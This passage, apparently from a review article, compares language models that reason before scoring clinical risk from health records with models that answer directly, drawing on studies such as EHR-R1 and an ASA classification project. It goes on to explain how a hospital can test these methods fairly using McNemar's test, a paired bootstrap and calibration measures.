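| Long stay, AUPRC | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.750 |
| Readmission, AUPRC | 0.341 | 0.346 | 0.332 |
| Average AUPRC | 0.530 | 0.524 | 0.482 |
| Average AUROC | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.866 |

Reasoning before the score lowered AUROC slightly and AUPRC considerably, mostly on death and long stays. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because training changed more of the model in the reasoning version, and its results come from a single training run, while the direct results average five.

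The reasoning is also an unreliable account of the evidence. Rewarding the model for citing real findings cut the share of cited findings that matched nothing in the patient's record from 58% to 44%. The true share is probably lower, because the matching program compares words and misses some valid paraphrases, such as "kidney failure" for "renal failure". When Shin and Kim hid the cited findings from the part of the model that reads single events, the answers changed no more than when they hid uncited ones. The model could still see a summary of the whole record, so the cited findings may have reached it that way.

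The probabilities were too high on average at another hospital system. On records from Stanford, the average predicted probability of a long stay was 0.57, but only 31% of patients stayed that long.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on MIMIC-IV. The models learned first from 3.5 million examples without reasoning, then from 300,000 examples with it, and finally through reinforcement learning. The researchers report F1 for predicting what comes next in a record, such as the next diagnosis, test or drug.

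The 72-billion-parameter model started with an F1 of 0.332, and training without reasoning raised it to 0.604. After the later training stages, it scored 0.628 when answering directly and 0.642 when reasoning first. Nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement came before the model was trained on any reasoning examples. Of the later rise from 0.604 to 0.642, the extra training added 0.024 and reasoning before the answer added 0.014, though Liao and colleagues credit all of it to reasoning before the answer.

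Before training, the smaller models did worse when they reasoned first. F1 fell from 0.154 to 0.139 for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and from 0.243 to 0.229 for the 8-billion-parameter version. After all the training, reasoning first raised F1 by 0.014 and 0.028, respectively.

On 18 yes-or-no predictions such as death and readmission, the largest model had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.825 for the best untrained model. But Liao and colleagues did not test those predictions with and without reasoning, and their reasoning examples covered only the next-event tasks, so these results do not show that reasoning improves risk scores.

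The next table puts the three projects side by side.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE, AUPRC for death | 0.267 | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| GLoC-EHR, average AUPRC for three outcomes | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.482 |
| EHR-R1, F1 for the next event | 0.332 | 0.604 | 0.642 |

In every row, training on outcomes or events brought a far larger gain than reasoning did. The TRIAGE figures are for PhysioNet 2012 after supervised training. The final version reached 0.590, but there is no direct-answer version to compare it with. Its two-sided rationales added 0.03, only slightly more than the variation of about 0.02 between runs.

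### A statistical model beside a language model

Another design gives the structured data to a statistical model and the notes to a language model. Pabalan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, tried this design for assigning ASA classes to 3,000 surgical patients in Arkansas. XGBoost used more than 400 variables, such as laboratory values and medications, while GPT-4o read the notes separately. They prompted GPT-4o to extract the relevant facts, grade the severity of each disease and then choose a class, so it reasoned before it scored. They combined the two results in a weighted average.

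Neither model received the other's answer. Pabalan and colleagues also built versions in which GPT-4o received XGBoost's prediction for the uncertain cases, but they were concerned that it would influence GPT-4o's own prediction.

On 500 test patients, the combination chose the same class as the anaesthetist 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of four or five patients. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class, was 0.530 for the combination and 0.493 for GPT-4o alone, but the combination's uncertainty range was 0.350 to 0.600.

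Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so a few patients in a rare class can change it a lot. On the 500 patients that the researchers used to choose a design, GPT-4o alone scored 0.642, above the ceiling of 0.59 that they estimated from two anaesthetists. Only two of those patients were in class 5, and GPT-4o got both right. Without that class, its score was about 0.55.

The combination also weakens the link between the rationale and the score. GPT-4o's rationale lists the patient's illnesses and their severity, but the class depends partly on XGBoost. If XGBoost moved the hernia patient from class 3 to class 2, a paragraph about her HbA1c would not explain the change.

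Simpler ways of splitting the work keep that link. For a rule-based score, the model can write out the values it found and leave the arithmetic to code. For a rating scale, the reader gets a grade and a reason for each symptom with item-then-sum scoring.

### A fair local test

A hospital that wants to know whether reason-then-score works on its own patients needs at least four methods to compare.

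| Method | Output | What the comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | score | |
| Score-then-explain | score, reasons | Effect of asking for an explanation |
| Reason-then-score | reasons, score | Effect of the order |
| Simple trained model | score | Whether the language model is needed |

The three prompts should use the same model version, records and settings, with any built-in reasoning either on for all three or off for all three. Score-then-explain and reason-then-score should differ only in the order of two JSON fields. The simple model can be a logistic regression on a few recorded values. Prompts and thresholds should be chosen on one group of patients and tested on another, because a choice that does well on the first group may have done so by chance.

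Each prompt should run several times on every patient, because sampled replies vary. Five runs on 200 patients still provide evidence about 200 patients, not 1,000. A hospital that will run the model once per patient should report the average accuracy of single runs, and one that will average the scores from several replies should test the accuracy of the averaged score.

An evaluation has to include replies that lack a score. On the Stanford records, 2.6% of the chains from Shin and Kim's model gave no answer. AUROC was 0.771 without those patients and 0.767 when each of them was assigned a risk of 0.5. A clinic should replace each missing score with whatever it would use in practice, such as the base rate or a clinician's own score, and report how many scores were missing for each prompt.

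### How many patients must change

Suppose the hospital tests two prompts for assigning ASA classes on 200 patients. Score-then-explain gets 140 right and reason-then-score gets 150, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Because both prompts scored the same patients, the comparison depends on how many patients only one of them got right.

| | Reason-then-score right | Reason-then-score wrong |
|---|---|---|
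| Score-then-explain right | 130 | 10 |
| Score-then-explain wrong | 20 | 40 |

The two prompts did equally well on the 170 patients in the other two cells. For the remaining 30, called discordant, one prompt was right and the other wrong. If the order of the fields made no difference, each prompt would be equally likely to be the right one for a discordant patient. Thirty fair coin tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, so this gain could easily be luck. This calculation is McNemar's exact test.

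The same gain of ten patients is stronger evidence when fewer patients are discordant:

| Only reason-then-score right | Only score-then-explain right | Discordant patients | Probability of a split at least this uneven by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 14 | 4 | 18 | 3% |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% |

Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%. Five discordant patients are too few to meet that standard, because even a 5–0 split happens by luck 6% of the time. Pabalan and colleagues' gain of four or five patients from adding XGBoost is therefore too small to pass the test, however the discordant patients were split.

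If the discordant patients split two to one, the p-value falls below 5% when there are 42 of them. That takes 280 patients in total if 15% are discordant, as in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-to-one advantage, the hospital needs about 70 discordant patients, or roughly 470 patients in total.

The two prompts will disagree on some patients just because the model ran again. In Chen's study of Reddit posts, repeating the same reasoning prompt changed 15% to 19% of the severity labels for the two larger models. The hospital should also compare two runs of the same prompt. If those runs disagree about as often as the two prompts do, the order of the fields probably has little effect.

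### Testing predicted risks

A single prediction of outcome risk can't be judged right or wrong, so the hospital has to compare whole sets of scores. Shin and Kim used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test patients, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. For each sample, it calculates the difference in AUROC between the two methods. The range of the middle 95% of these differences shows how uncertain the gain is.

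The number of patients who have the outcome limits this test. If 3% of patients die, a sample of 200 contains about six deaths. Moving one of those six from the top of the risk ranking to the middle lowers AUROC by about 0.08, more than most reported prompting effects. Shin and Kim's test set for death had 6,804 admissions, about 214 of which ended in death.

The hospital should keep the natural share of deaths in its test data and report AUROC and AUPRC for ranking, and calibration error and the Brier score for the probabilities. For comparison, it should also report the simple trained model's results and the Brier score from giving every patient the base rate. In Shin and Kim's comparison, the reasoning model was about level with LightGBM on AUROC but well behind it on AUPRC, so a hospital that looked only at AUROC would have missed the difference.
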